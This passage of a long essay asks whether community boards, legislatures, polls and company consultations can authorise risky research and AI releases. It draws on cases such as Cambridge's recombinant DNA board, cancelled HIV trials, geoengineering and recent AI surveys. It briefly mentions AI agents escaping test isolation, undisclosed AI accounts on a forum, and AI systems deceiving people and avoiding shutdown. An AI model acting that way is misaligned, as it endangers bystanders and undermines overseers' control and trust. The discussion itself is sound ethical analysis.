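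Residents may also have been judging how natural the technology seemed rather than how risky it was. Another company, MosquitoMate, makes male mosquitoes sterile by infecting them with a bacterium. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* describes its insects as functionally equivalent to Oxitec's, but the public received them far more warmly, possibly because the method seemed more natural. A community that refuses a technology because it sounds unnatural denies protection against dengue to members who wanted it, so it owes them a somewhat better reason.

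### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease, and in 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. Harvard University then planned a laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier experiments that the guidelines allowed.

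The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. After crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council asked for a pause in these experiments, and the universities complied. The city then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, but no one who did this kind of research. The board questioned scientists on both sides for several months.

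In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended allowing the work under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards such as closer monitoring of laboratory staff. The council passed an ordinance along these lines in February. It also bound private companies, which the federal guidelines did not, and prohibited the most dangerous class of experiment.

Cambridge is probably the best precedent for community authorisation of research. The board had time to learn, heard from people who disagreed with one another, and did not rely on Harvard to assess the danger. It only gave advice, so the decision remained with councillors whom residents could vote out. The outcome also suggests that when a community has the power to refuse research, well-informed laypeople may prefer to attach conditions instead, which gives scientists less reason to fear them.

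The board's boundary was also imperfect, because a dangerous microbe could have crossed the river to Boston, whose residents had no say. But people mainly feared an accident in or near a laboratory, so Cambridge reasonably approximated the area at risk. No epidemic followed. That is reassuring about the safety of the experiments, but it is weak evidence that the procedure worked, because there would probably have been no epidemic even if the council had never intervened.

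### Two cancelled HIV trials

Two proposed HIV trials would have needed informed consent from each woman who took part, because the women would have been research subjects. The trials are still relevant to bystanders because organised groups helped to stop both, even though no one had settled who could refuse on the women's behalf.

In the early 2000s, researchers wanted to test whether tenofovir, a drug already used to treat HIV, would also prevent infection. They planned to enrol sex workers in Cambodia and women at high risk of infection in West Africa, including Cameroon. In Cambodia, a sex workers' union called the Women's Network for Unity demanded insurance that would continue after the trial. The NIH could not commit money beyond the trial's end. The researchers pursued the issue privately, and the women left repeated meetings feeling that nobody would answer them.

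In Cameroon, the funders had studied the views of likely participants thoroughly, but they refused to say whom they had spoken to, in order to protect the women's privacy. Their refusal encouraged talk of a cover-up. Two members of a local organisation worked with activists in Paris to bring the story to French television. They raised some serious concerns, such as what care a woman would receive if she became infected during the trial, but also made false claims, including that the consent forms existed only in English. Rumours spread that the pills contained HIV. The authorities in both countries cancelled the trials.

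The drug later proved very effective at preventing HIV when taken consistently. The United States approved it for prevention in 2012, and more than 3.5 million people worldwide received preventive pills at least once in 2023. Steel thinks the whole field might have moved faster if the early trials had succeeded, and that a better strategy for working with the community could plausibly have saved those trials.

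These were not refusals by a community in any useful sense. The union spoke for its members, but no one had agreed whether it spoke for all the women the trial might enrol, and the activists in Paris certainly did not speak for them. The Cambodian government had the legal power to refuse, but it was poorly placed to represent the women, since 75 per cent of sex workers in Phnom Penh said in one study from the time that police had beaten them within the past year. A recognised body with the power to approve or refuse the trial might have reached the same result, but it could also have chosen to approve, and its members would have lived with the consequences of either decision.

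### What a valid authorisation needs

These cases suggest that a community's permission can justify exposing its members to a risk only if:

- the community is a definable group that bears most of the risk
- a body that its members accept as representative makes the decision
- that body gets information from people independent of the researchers
- it can refuse, and the researchers will respect the refusal
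- it can stop the project later

Each of these is harder to meet than it sounds. Informing people, for example, doesn't guarantee that they understand. In *Ethical and practical considerations arising from community consultation*, Egesa, Ssali and colleagues (2022) describe preparing for a trial in Uganda that would infect volunteers with a parasitic worm. They first obtained permission from the leaders of a university and a fishing community, then took 40 people through brochures, discussions and a mock consent form. The participants answered about three-quarters of a ten-question test correctly. But only 17 of the 40 correctly answered whether volunteers would personally benefit, which is among the most important things to know before agreeing. People voting on an AI test would rarely get that much instruction, so a small board that studies the matter for months, as in Cambridge, may be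 a better judge than a referendum.

An independent evaluation costs money, and often only the project can pay for it. Thizy and colleagues recognised that an evaluation funded by the researchers would raise doubts about its independence, and that other funding might be scarce. A city could address this problem by charging the developer a fee and choosing the experts itself.

The power to refuse also protects people less if researchers can keep asking elsewhere. If ten towns decide independently whether to allow a test, and each has a one-in-five chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 89 per cent. This does no harm if the risk stays in the town that agreed. But if the risk spreads to the other nine, the town that is most willing, or most in need of money, has in effect decided for them.

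A community that has the right to stop research will sometimes be unable to exercise it. The gene-drive workshop proposed that communities should have repeated opportunities to change or end an agreement. They could use these opportunities while the mosquitoes remained in cages, but after a release, a self-sustaining gene drive could go on spreading whatever the community decided. The last decision before the release would therefore deserve much more caution than the earlier ones.

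### A platform, a hospital and a city

An experiment confined to one online forum can come close to meeting these conditions. The members of r/ChangeMyView were the people most exposed to the Zurich team's AI accounts. They shared a forum where people could assume that they were arguing with other people, and no single member could agree to give that up on behalf of the rest. Moderators can refuse an experiment and ban its accounts, but they are volunteers whom the members did not elect, so their permission would carry more weight if they consulted the members first.

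The researchers' worry about secrecy need not prevent community authorisation. Members could vote on whether to allow experiments with undisclosed AI during the coming year, with a limit on the number of comments and a ban on profiling users or posing as trauma victims. The moderators would then review each proposal in private. Members would know that an experiment was possible but not when it was running, and those who disliked the idea could stay away, which the residents of Key Haven could not have done. Suspicious members might be harder to persuade, so the results would differ a little from those of a completely secret study. Because the forum is so large, members would also have to accept a decision made by the small minority who voted.

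A security test is harder to confine. The owners of the outside accounts that OpenAI's agents used did not belong to any one group, so nobody could have given permission for them all. A platform's permission covers only a test that stays on the platform, and the developer would have had to show in advance that the test would stay there.

A hospital might want to try an AI system for deciding which emergency patients to see first. Patients it moves down the queue run a risk even if the doctors and treatments stay the same, and a single patient's refusal can't restore the old queue for everyone. Most of these patients live nearby, so the hospital could give a binding vote to a panel of patients and residents, pay for advice from doctors with no connection to the vendor, and agree in advance on how many dangerous delays would end the trial. If that limit were reached, staff could go back to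 the old method within minutes. Visitors from out of town would have no vote, but they would be a small share of the people at risk.

Cities often contain most of the people a trial puts at risk but lack the power to refuse it. In August 2023, a California state commission allowed two companies, Waymo and Cruise, to run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials. Nearly all the pedestrians at risk were in the city, it had an elected government, and the companies could take the cars off the road. But the city could only argue its case before the commission. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and a different state agency suspended the company's permits. The state could argue that a patchwork of local bans would make a regional service impossible, and that blind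 passengers elsewhere would lose out. This is a reason to hesitate before giving every city a veto over a finished service, but a weaker reason to deny one to a city where a company is still testing.

### Where there is no community

A worldwide release usually fails the first condition. People in Lima and Oslo may face much the same risk from a model that helps fraudsters or hackers, but they share no body that could speak for them all. Asking each country separately would bring back the problem of the single refusal on a larger scale. If each of the United Nations' 193 member states independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 14 per cent. If the developer needed only one country's approval, it could pick the most permissive.

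Some releases put an identifiable group at much greater risk than everyone else. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that imitates voices in Faroese, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers. Fraudsters could use it mainly against people who understand the language. Most of them live in the Faroe Islands, whose parliament could commission independent advice. The developer could ask the parliament for permission and accept a refusal. But if the developer published the model's weights, the parliament could not effectively withdraw its permission later. With a hosted service, it could still do so after the first fraudulent calls.

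No body equivalent to the Faroese parliament can authorise the release of a general-purpose model. The developer could still consult widely, and might learn a good deal from groups that know how criminals would use the model against them. But if it released the model over their objections, it could not claim that consulting them amounted to getting their authorisation.

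## Whether a democratic decision can authorise the risk

A legislature might be able to give permission for a risk that falls on a whole country, though no town or online forum can. A parliament that allows nuclear power stations decides for people who voted against it, didn't vote or have never thought about reactors. Perhaps it could authorise a dangerous AI test or release in the same way.

A democratic decision is not consent. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a citizen who votes against a power station gets it anyway if enough other people want it. Even a vote in favour is a doubtful sign of consent, since the result would almost certainly have been the same without it. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* that democracies can't be a means of giving consent, let alone informed consent, and that voters' ignorance and irrationality limit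 how far democratic deliberation can improve the rules on consent. He seems right that voting isn't consenting. But a state doesn't need each citizen's consent to collect taxes or set speed limits, so it may be able to authorise a risk on other grounds.

### Why the losing side might have to accept the result

People who live near one another can't avoid putting one another at risk, so they can't all have a veto over those risks. Steel thinks it makes sense instead for the community as a whole to decide how people may drive and how sturdy their floors must be. The community can't avoid deciding, because having no speed limit means letting drivers choose, and pedestrians may object to that too.

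People disagree about which rule is best, but the same rule has to apply to all of them. If every adult has an equal say in making it, nobody's judgement counts for more than anyone else's. Someone who ignores the rule because she voted against it treats her judgement as worth more than her neighbours'. She may campaign to change the rule, but she should follow it until she succeeds. Philosophers such as Thomas Christiano have defended versions of this argument.

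If the argument for democratic authority is sound, a legislature could allow security tests of AI models under strict conditions. The developer would have to meet those conditions, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have to put up with the small remaining risk, even if they had opposed the law. But the argument applies only to rules that everyone had a say in making. A developer that simply starts a test has made a private decision, which others have no duty to respect as they would a law.

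Ontario ran a basic income trial in which it randomly selected people on low incomes in three cities to apply for a guaranteed minimum, $16,989 a year for a single person. MacKay and Chakrabarti use this trial in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* to introduce their argument that some government policy experiments don't require participants' informed consent. They argue that this depends partly on which institution conducts or authorises the experiment. This is plausible, because a government entitled to change welfare payments for everyone may also be entitled to change them for some people to see what happens. An AI company has no such power over the public, so it would have to get its authority from a government that does.

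### Steel's argument from lawful research

Steel believes that medical researchers in democratic states normally have this authority already. Communities have a right to allow or forbid research that affects them, and they exercise it by electing governments that regulate research. Researchers who obey the regulations therefore have the community's permission and don't need to ask for it again at a town meeting.

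Meetings can still improve the quality of the permission, especially where elected institutions work badly, but it matters whether they improve permission or create it. Researchers may not enrol a competent adult who refuses to join a painful and disabling study, however valuable the study might be. If communities had to consent in the same sense, no benefit to patients could outweigh a community's refusal. But if the law has already given permission, researchers may weigh the value of further meetings against their disadvantages, and Steel would accept only small setbacks to health research for the sake of respect and empowerment.

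One objection is that sex workers in a country that despises them can hardly regard a health ministry's approval as their own. Steel accepts that some governments can't speak for some of their people, but he wants to keep the exception narrow because every state has marginalised groups and nearly every law affects them. If their marginalisation cancelled the state's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, zoning and fire safety, and no existing government would have any authority left.

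That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect political equality, but a government may have authority over some matters and not others. If a government's police beat sex workers, those workers have reason to reject its decisions about trials on sex workers, even if they should still obey its fire regulations.

When a state clearly can't speak for the people affected, Steel suggests comparing them to a patient who has lost the capacity to decide and has no one to represent him. If the patient will probably wake up soon, and the treatment isn't urgent but the choice depends heavily on his values, doctors should wait. If delay would harm him and nearly anyone would want the treatment, they should treat him. Similarly, researchers in an authoritarian state should sometimes create a process through which the community can give or refuse permission, and sometimes proceed without one.

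Steel's example of research that could proceed is a study in Burkina Faso of roof coatings that reflect sunlight and keep houses cool, since hardly anyone believes that people should go on suffering from the heat. He is more cautious about research that a society finds controversial. Researchers who are unsure whether a proper democratic process would approve their work have a strong reason not to go ahead. By this standard, a company could probably test a medical translation tool in an authoritarian state, but not a system that helps the police identify protesters.

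### When no law addresses the risk

Steel holds that researchers need only obey a democratic state's general laws, unless the state requires more. This is plausible for medical research, which legislators and regulators have dealt with for decades. But US research rules rarely cover privately funded AI tests. If no other rule deals with the danger to bystanders, the fact that a developer obeyed the law may show only that nobody has made a relevant one.

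In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require a safety test, and officials had grounds to seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress required evidence of safety the following year. The fact that Americans' representatives had not forbidden untested medicines until then hardly means that Americans had authorised them.

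A legislature that debates whether to require isolated AI tests, and votes against it, has made a decision. Voters can find out who supported it and remove them. If the legislature never considered the matter, it has made no decision and there is no losing side to respect one. Deadlock is not much better as a source of permission, because neither the supporters nor the opponents of a rule have won.

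A developer could answer that in a free society people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and that nobody could invent anything if each new activity needed a vote. This is a good reason not to punish the developer afterwards. But people can wrong one another without breaking the law, so bystanders may still have a complaint even if the test was legal. The law also already forbids breaking into other companies' servers, so a developer whose agents did this could claim at most that the test itself was legal.

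Lobbying raises a different difficulty, because the legislators did consider the risk. Suppose they planned to require developers to warn any company a test might reach, and developers persuaded them to drop the requirement. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) points out that people don't ordinarily consider it undemocratic for private interests to argue for policies that benefit them. Many political theorists even regard competition between interest groups as essential to democracy.

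This defence works best when the other side can lobby too. Carmakers and cyclists both have organisations, but people who will be defrauded with the help of next year's model don't yet know they will be victims, so they are hard to organise. Developers also hold most of the evidence about their own tests. If a company told legislators that its tests were safely isolated when it had already seen agents escape, the resulting law would have the same defect as a consent form that hid a known side effect, because the legislators would not have decided on the risk the public actually faced. The company could not fix this by arguing that fully informed legislators would have voted the same way, since a hypothetical vote, like hypothetical consent, does not authorise anything.

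### The dispute over "democratizing AI"

If legislatures often overlook the risks of AI, one remedy would be to involve the public directly in decisions about how companies build and use it. Advocates call this "democratizing AI", although technology companies also use the phrase for making AI cheaper or easier to use. An essay in New Global Politics objects to the companies' usage because democracy requires a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. An open-weight release may give millions of people access to a model without giving the people harmed by it any say in whether it was released.

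In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation doesn't answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He also thinks it is a poor remedy for the injustices that motivate it, and morally short-sighted because the public can overlook important problems. He would prefer to make the administrative bodies that already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

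His objection about resources is strong, because few people have time to study the design of every chatbot, and those who do are unlikely to be typical of the public. But existing governance makes participation redundant only if it covers the risk in question, and it may not cover a private test that endangers strangers. The objection about legitimacy is also more convincing for a company that designs a recipe app than for one that exposes people to serious harm they can't avoid.

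In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks, and warn only against rejecting it too early. In remarks published by Publix, Annette Zimmermann adds that companies often present decisions as purely technical when those decisions also depend on values.

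Engineers are the right people to say how likely an agent is to escape from a test. But some of the decisions that matter most to bystanders are about how much danger they should bear so that the test can happen sooner, and engineers' training gives them no special authority over that. Elected representatives could set a limit on that danger and leave an accountable regulator to apply it, which Himmelreich could accept.

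### People who have no vote

Suppose the US Congress, after a long and honest debate, passes a law allowing a company to release a model that exposes everyone in the world to the same small risk. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the people exposed. The other 96 per cent had no vote, so the argument that voters should respect a fair result doesn't apply to them.

Many political philosophers believe in the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Archon Fung and Sean Gray treat it as an alternative to the usual assumption that democracy belongs to the citizens of a fixed territory. They explain that people may feel they should have a say in another country's decision because it profoundly affects them, but that country's democracy gives them no way to influence it.

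The principle is hard to apply because it can include almost everyone, as Robert Goodin shows in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. If Americans reject the release, it won't affect anyone in Kenya, and Kenyans would seem to have had no claim to vote. To avoid this circle, one has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since voters could in principle put almost anything on the agenda, nearly everyone would get a vote on nearly every decision.

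Giving everyone in the world a vote would be absurd for a decision about school lunches, but less so for a worldwide AI release, which exposes everyone to the risk. Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote. However, no institution could hold such an election. A company could ask a random sample of 1,000 people from around the world, about 40 of whom would be American, but their answer would bind nobody unless governments agreed beforehand to accept it.

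A more modest response is to limit what a country may authorise when it could harm people elsewhere. A smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal held Canada responsible in decisions in 1938 and 1941, although the smelter was a lawful Canadian business. Canada's permission therefore did not settle what the smelter could do to Americans. The tribunal required clear evidence of serious injury, however, so its reasoning is harder to apply to a risk that may never lead to harm.

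The world as a whole also resembles Steel's unrepresented patient, since no government can speak for it. Specialists disagree about the danger, people disagree about whether the benefits would be worth it, and nobody can confidently guess how humanity would vote. By Steel's test, that counts strongly against going ahead. A company could argue that people whom AI might cure would die while it waited for such a government. But unlike Steel's doctors, who hurry for the patient's sake, the company may be hurrying to beat its competitors.

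Future people can't vote either, but Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that this doesn't breach the principle, because present decisions can't affect people who live several generations from now. One defence of this claim is that a major decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born, none of whom will be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Even if this is correct, it doesn't apply to children already alive. Roughly three in ten people are under 18, and they would live with the consequences of an AI release for longer than most of the adults who voted on it.

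### Solar geoengineering and the right to opt out

People have debated the same difficulty over proposals to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with tiny particles in the upper atmosphere. Horton and colleagues cite estimates of about $5 billion to $50 billion a year for the direct costs, which some countries could afford alone. Everyone would live under the altered climate, including people who thought it was wrong or too dangerous.

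Bronislaw Szerszynski, Phil Macnaghten and others have argued that solar geoengineering is incompatible with democracy because, once it had begun, people would have little room to opt out and somebody would have to control it centrally for the whole planet. Mike Hulme concluded from the lack of an opt-out that nobody could ever govern it satisfactorily, and that nobody should therefore pursue it.

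Horton and colleagues reply that democracies have never given citizens a right to opt out of policies they dislike. If a law bans a cheap but polluting manufacturing process, the factory owners who use it lose money. If they could exempt themselves, the pollution would continue. A right to opt out would also let people who benefit from a policy refuse to contribute and leave the cost to others. In *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?*, Reynolds, Horton and Keith (2018) add that such a right would make it even harder to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

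Horton and colleagues are right that people's inability to opt out of a risk doesn't show that a democracy could never authorise it, and the same holds for AI. But they also quote Rousseau's claim that anyone who lives in a country thereby consents to all its laws, which is a weaker argument. Hume objected that staying proves little when leaving is very hard, and nobody can leave the planet to escape a global risk.

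Their reply also assumes that some legitimate body has made the decision. They concede that global democracy is not likely soon, and suggest judging geoengineering against the imperfect world that exists rather than an ideal one. By that standard, existing international institutions might be good enough. They do see a threat to democracy when one state or a handful of states acts against the wishes of the international community. A company's worldwide release of a powerful model, approved only by its home government or by no government, is closer to that case than to the case of a citizen who obeys a law she voted against.

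In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) question whether everyone has an equal right to refuse. They accept that consent matters in the debate about solar geoengineering, but argue that others may override a refusal by the main contributors to the emissions that caused the climate crisis. It does seem unfair for a country that grew rich by burning coal to block a remedy that might save people in a poorer one.

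The argument applies more easily to governments than to individuals, because a rich country contains children and poor people who have emitted very little and would also live under the altered climate. Nor does the argument weaken the refusals of low-emitting countries, so it could not authorise geoengineering if many of them objected. In AI, it would mainly weaken the position of developers. A company whose model had helped criminals would have a poor claim to block a costly safety measure, but a pensioner who had done nothing to create the danger would still have a claim to refuse further risk.

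### What a majority may not decide

Even if everyone could vote, a majority might lack the authority to make some decisions. Most democracies protect certain rights against majorities, so 51 per cent of voters can't enslave the rest. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin argues that even an ideal democracy should limit what people may vote on, and that these limits come from the logic of democracy itself. A vote to abolish all future votes is a natural example.

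These limits can't include a right against every risk of death, since democracies build roads and run vaccination programmes that kill a few people. Horton and colleagues doubt that geoengineering would violate fundamental rights more than taxation, conscription or the compulsory purchase of land does. Of these, conscription is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a majority may never expose an unwilling person to serious danger. But its defenders usually justify it as necessary to resist an attack, and few would let a state conscript people to increase a company's profits.

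A vote can't always authorise a risk just because the majority exposes itself as much as the minority, although this might seem to make the risk easier to defend than conscription. Suppose a country of 50 million people could make its economy grow much faster by holding a lottery and killing the losers, 1 per cent of the population. No vote could authorise this, even though every voter faced the same chance of being killed. Now suppose the country could get the same growth from an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of killing all 50 million. Each person would face the same risk as in the lottery, for the same benefit. Anyone who thinks the lottery violates the rights of those who voted against it needs to explain why the AI system doesn't.

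The lottery requires officials to kill people deliberately, whereas the developers of the AI system would be trying to keep everyone safe. This difference matters, but it hardly makes a 1 per cent risk of death acceptable to someone who gains little from the growth. The case for letting a majority accept the risk is stronger if the risk is much smaller, or if the system would save many lives, including those of people who voted against it. A risk of death to all therefore does not automatically violate a right that a majority must respect, but it can do so at probabilities that some AI researchers consider realistic.

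### Decisions that later voters cannot reverse

People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can try again. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Horton and colleagues cite, argues that democracies are stable partly because no party is permanently out of power and no policy is permanently ruled out. Ontario's basic income trial was easy to reverse. Voters elected a different government in 2018, and it ended the trial early.

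A later election can't recall an open-weight model or bring back people an AI system has killed. The losing side and citizens who were too young to vote are therefore asked to accept a decision they can never change. This weakens the decision's authority but doesn't remove it altogether, because democracies regularly make irreversible decisions, such as flooding valleys to build dams or sending soldiers to war. Refusing a technology can also have irreversible effects, since patients may die before a later government allows it.

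Some decisions are reversible in law but very hard to reverse in practice. Later voters could stop a programme that cools the planet with particles in the atmosphere, but if it stopped suddenly after several decades, much of the warming it had masked would return within years. Similarly, a country whose hospitals and power grid depended on an AI system might be unable to switch it off, even if the developer still controlled it.

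A state could require more than a single majority vote for decisions of this kind. Sweden's parliament, for example, normally changes the constitution only by passing the same proposal twice, with a general election in between. If a legislature used this procedure for the release of a very dangerous model's weights, opponents could campaign on the issue before the decision became final. The wait might last several years, which would harm patients if the model could help to cure diseases. But the developer could offer a restricted hosted version in the meantime, so that patients got some of the benefit while voters could still change their minds.

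## What the public has been asked about AI, and what it has authorised

A country could hold two votes before allowing the release of a dangerous model, but so far people have mostly been asked other questions. Pollsters ask whether AI is developing too fast, companies ask how their chatbots should behave, and campaigners collect signatures. Whether any of this could count as permission depends on who answered, what they knew and whether anyone had to act on the answer.

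### Asking what people think

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

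Before answering, the respondents read a description of the technology, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces with the full results. They read that superhuman AI would invent new technologies, solve problems that have defeated people for centuries and design even better AI. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. This is more information than pollsters usually provide, but the respondents could not question anyone about it, whereas the citizens' board in Cambridge questioned scientists for months.

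The 64 per cent combines two groups, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. Thirty per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, a condition that a developer might one day claim to have met. The article discloses that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.

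The institute also says that only 5 per cent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That figure includes only people who wanted developers to go "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette also offered a milder answer, development through normal business processes. In its tables, 16 per cent chose one of these two answers for superhuman AI, which is still a small minority but about three times the institute's figure.

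Pollsters who do not campaign on AI have found similar unease. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, the centre interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Sixty-four per cent, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 per cent thought too slowly. The two polls asked different questions, so their matching figures of 64 per cent are a coincidence.

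The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. This distrust makes it harder for a developer to argue that the government's inaction reflects what voters want, although it doesn't cancel a legislature's authority.

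### How the wording changes the answer

Answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on the wording. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. In the institute's own survey, however, 66 per cent called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

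These answers are compatible, because someone can think extinction is an excellent reason to avoid a technology without thinking it likely. The 23 per cent who called extinction a bad reason are harder to interpret. Some may have thought the danger wasn't real, and others may have misread the scale, on which "good" meant a good reason against development.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China. This may be consistent with the institute's finding that 30 per cent would never allow superhuman AI, because the institute asked about a system that doesn't exist yet, while CBS News asked about AI in general, which includes software that people already use at work.

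A slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but a person can be surprised by the pace and still be pleased with it. Comparisons over time are safer when the question stays the same. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

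Some respondents agree with whatever a pollster proposes. In the institute's survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. The institute presents this as a preference for strict oversight, but regulation "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64 per cent supported. More than a third of respondents must therefore have wanted AI regulated both like pharmaceuticals and like software. The two are not strictly contradictory, but most governments let a company sell software without the years of trials that a new drug needs, and a legislator could use the survey to defend either approach.

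A better test is to give different people different versions of a question. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examined whether the preferences of 1,007 likely voters stayed the same when the wording changed. A majority preferred measures to make deployment safe over an outright ban or no restrictions. This is closer to the CBS News result than to a reading of the 2025 survey as a demand for prohibition.

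Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz about what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores. This seems to refute the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Those who had heard about these dangers therefore scored higher, so the quiz partly measured the concern it was supposed to explain. Respondents who described themselves as advanced or expert were more favourable to unrestricted development than the public as a whole, though nobody checked their expertise.

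### What a poll can support

These polls recorded opinions and did not authorise or forbid anything. A respondent who says that AI is moving too fast, or at about the right pace, has neither refused nor agreed to a particular test, such as releasing an agent near her employer's servers. Her answer changes nothing by itself, so she has little reason to study the issue before answering. The polls were also American, and most of the people exposed by a worldwide release live elsewhere.

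Polls are more useful for challenging a developer's claim that people would agree to its risks if asked than for supporting it. A company that makes this claim must explain why so many people want it to slow down. Steel similarly advises holding back controversial research that voters might not approve.

Polls also bear on Hansson's condition that people exposed to a risk must gain from the whole arrangement. In the ABC News poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, while 49 per cent called it bad for them personally and 50 per cent called it good for them. People can be wrong about what benefits them, but a developer can hardly treat it as obvious that everyone gains when about half the population of a rich country, where AI is widely available, thinks it is bad for them.

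When respondents to the 2025 survey were asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and technology companies fourth. This is some evidence that the public would delegate the decision. But no international scientific organisation currently has the power to stop a release, so the respondents' first choice can't yet fill that role.

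### Asking how a model should behave

Some companies have asked the public more specific questions than what they think of AI in general. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) described a survey about the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking.

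OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, because a random ranking would then have agreed about half the time. OpenAI admits that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

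Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content as a result. The participants therefore had some influence, but OpenAI did not show them the final proposals, and it warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy.

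A binding vote by the participants could have left bystanders worse off, because the participants judged each prompt in isolation. A political message that looks harmless in a single conversation may be dangerous if a campaign can produce a million of them, each adapted to its reader. OpenAI's reviewers considered this kind of mass manipulation, which would mostly harm people outside the conversation. This is a reasonable objection to letting the participants decide, but it is a reason to ask people about the wider danger too, and it doesn't give OpenAI any authority to accept that danger on their behalf.

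Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a more demanding exercise, a forum on AI agents held with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India read briefing materials that academics and civil society groups had vetted for balance. They discussed the subject in small online groups and questioned experts. The method, called deliberative polling, is meant to show what a representative sample would think if its members had time to learn about the subject.

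The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance, but less so if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, a fact the Zurich researchers had concealed from users of r/ChangeMyView.

User approval protects the user. If a man approves his agent's plan to check his neighbour's website for security flaws, the safeguard has worked as designed, but the neighbour is no safer. Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as how agents should be used and where users see the most value in them, but a bystander might have started with a different question.

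The companies did not commit to following the results. Meta calls the forum a "public consultation", and Cohere's chief AI officer said it underlined the importance of privacy, security and safeguards, which the company was already working on. It is hard to tell from such a response whether the public changed anything. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab planned another forum for 2026, and its *Understanding AI Adoption* gives the expected outcome as open reports and industry-wide recommendations. Meanwhile, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out, companies are already deploying agents, and so are making the decisions in practice.

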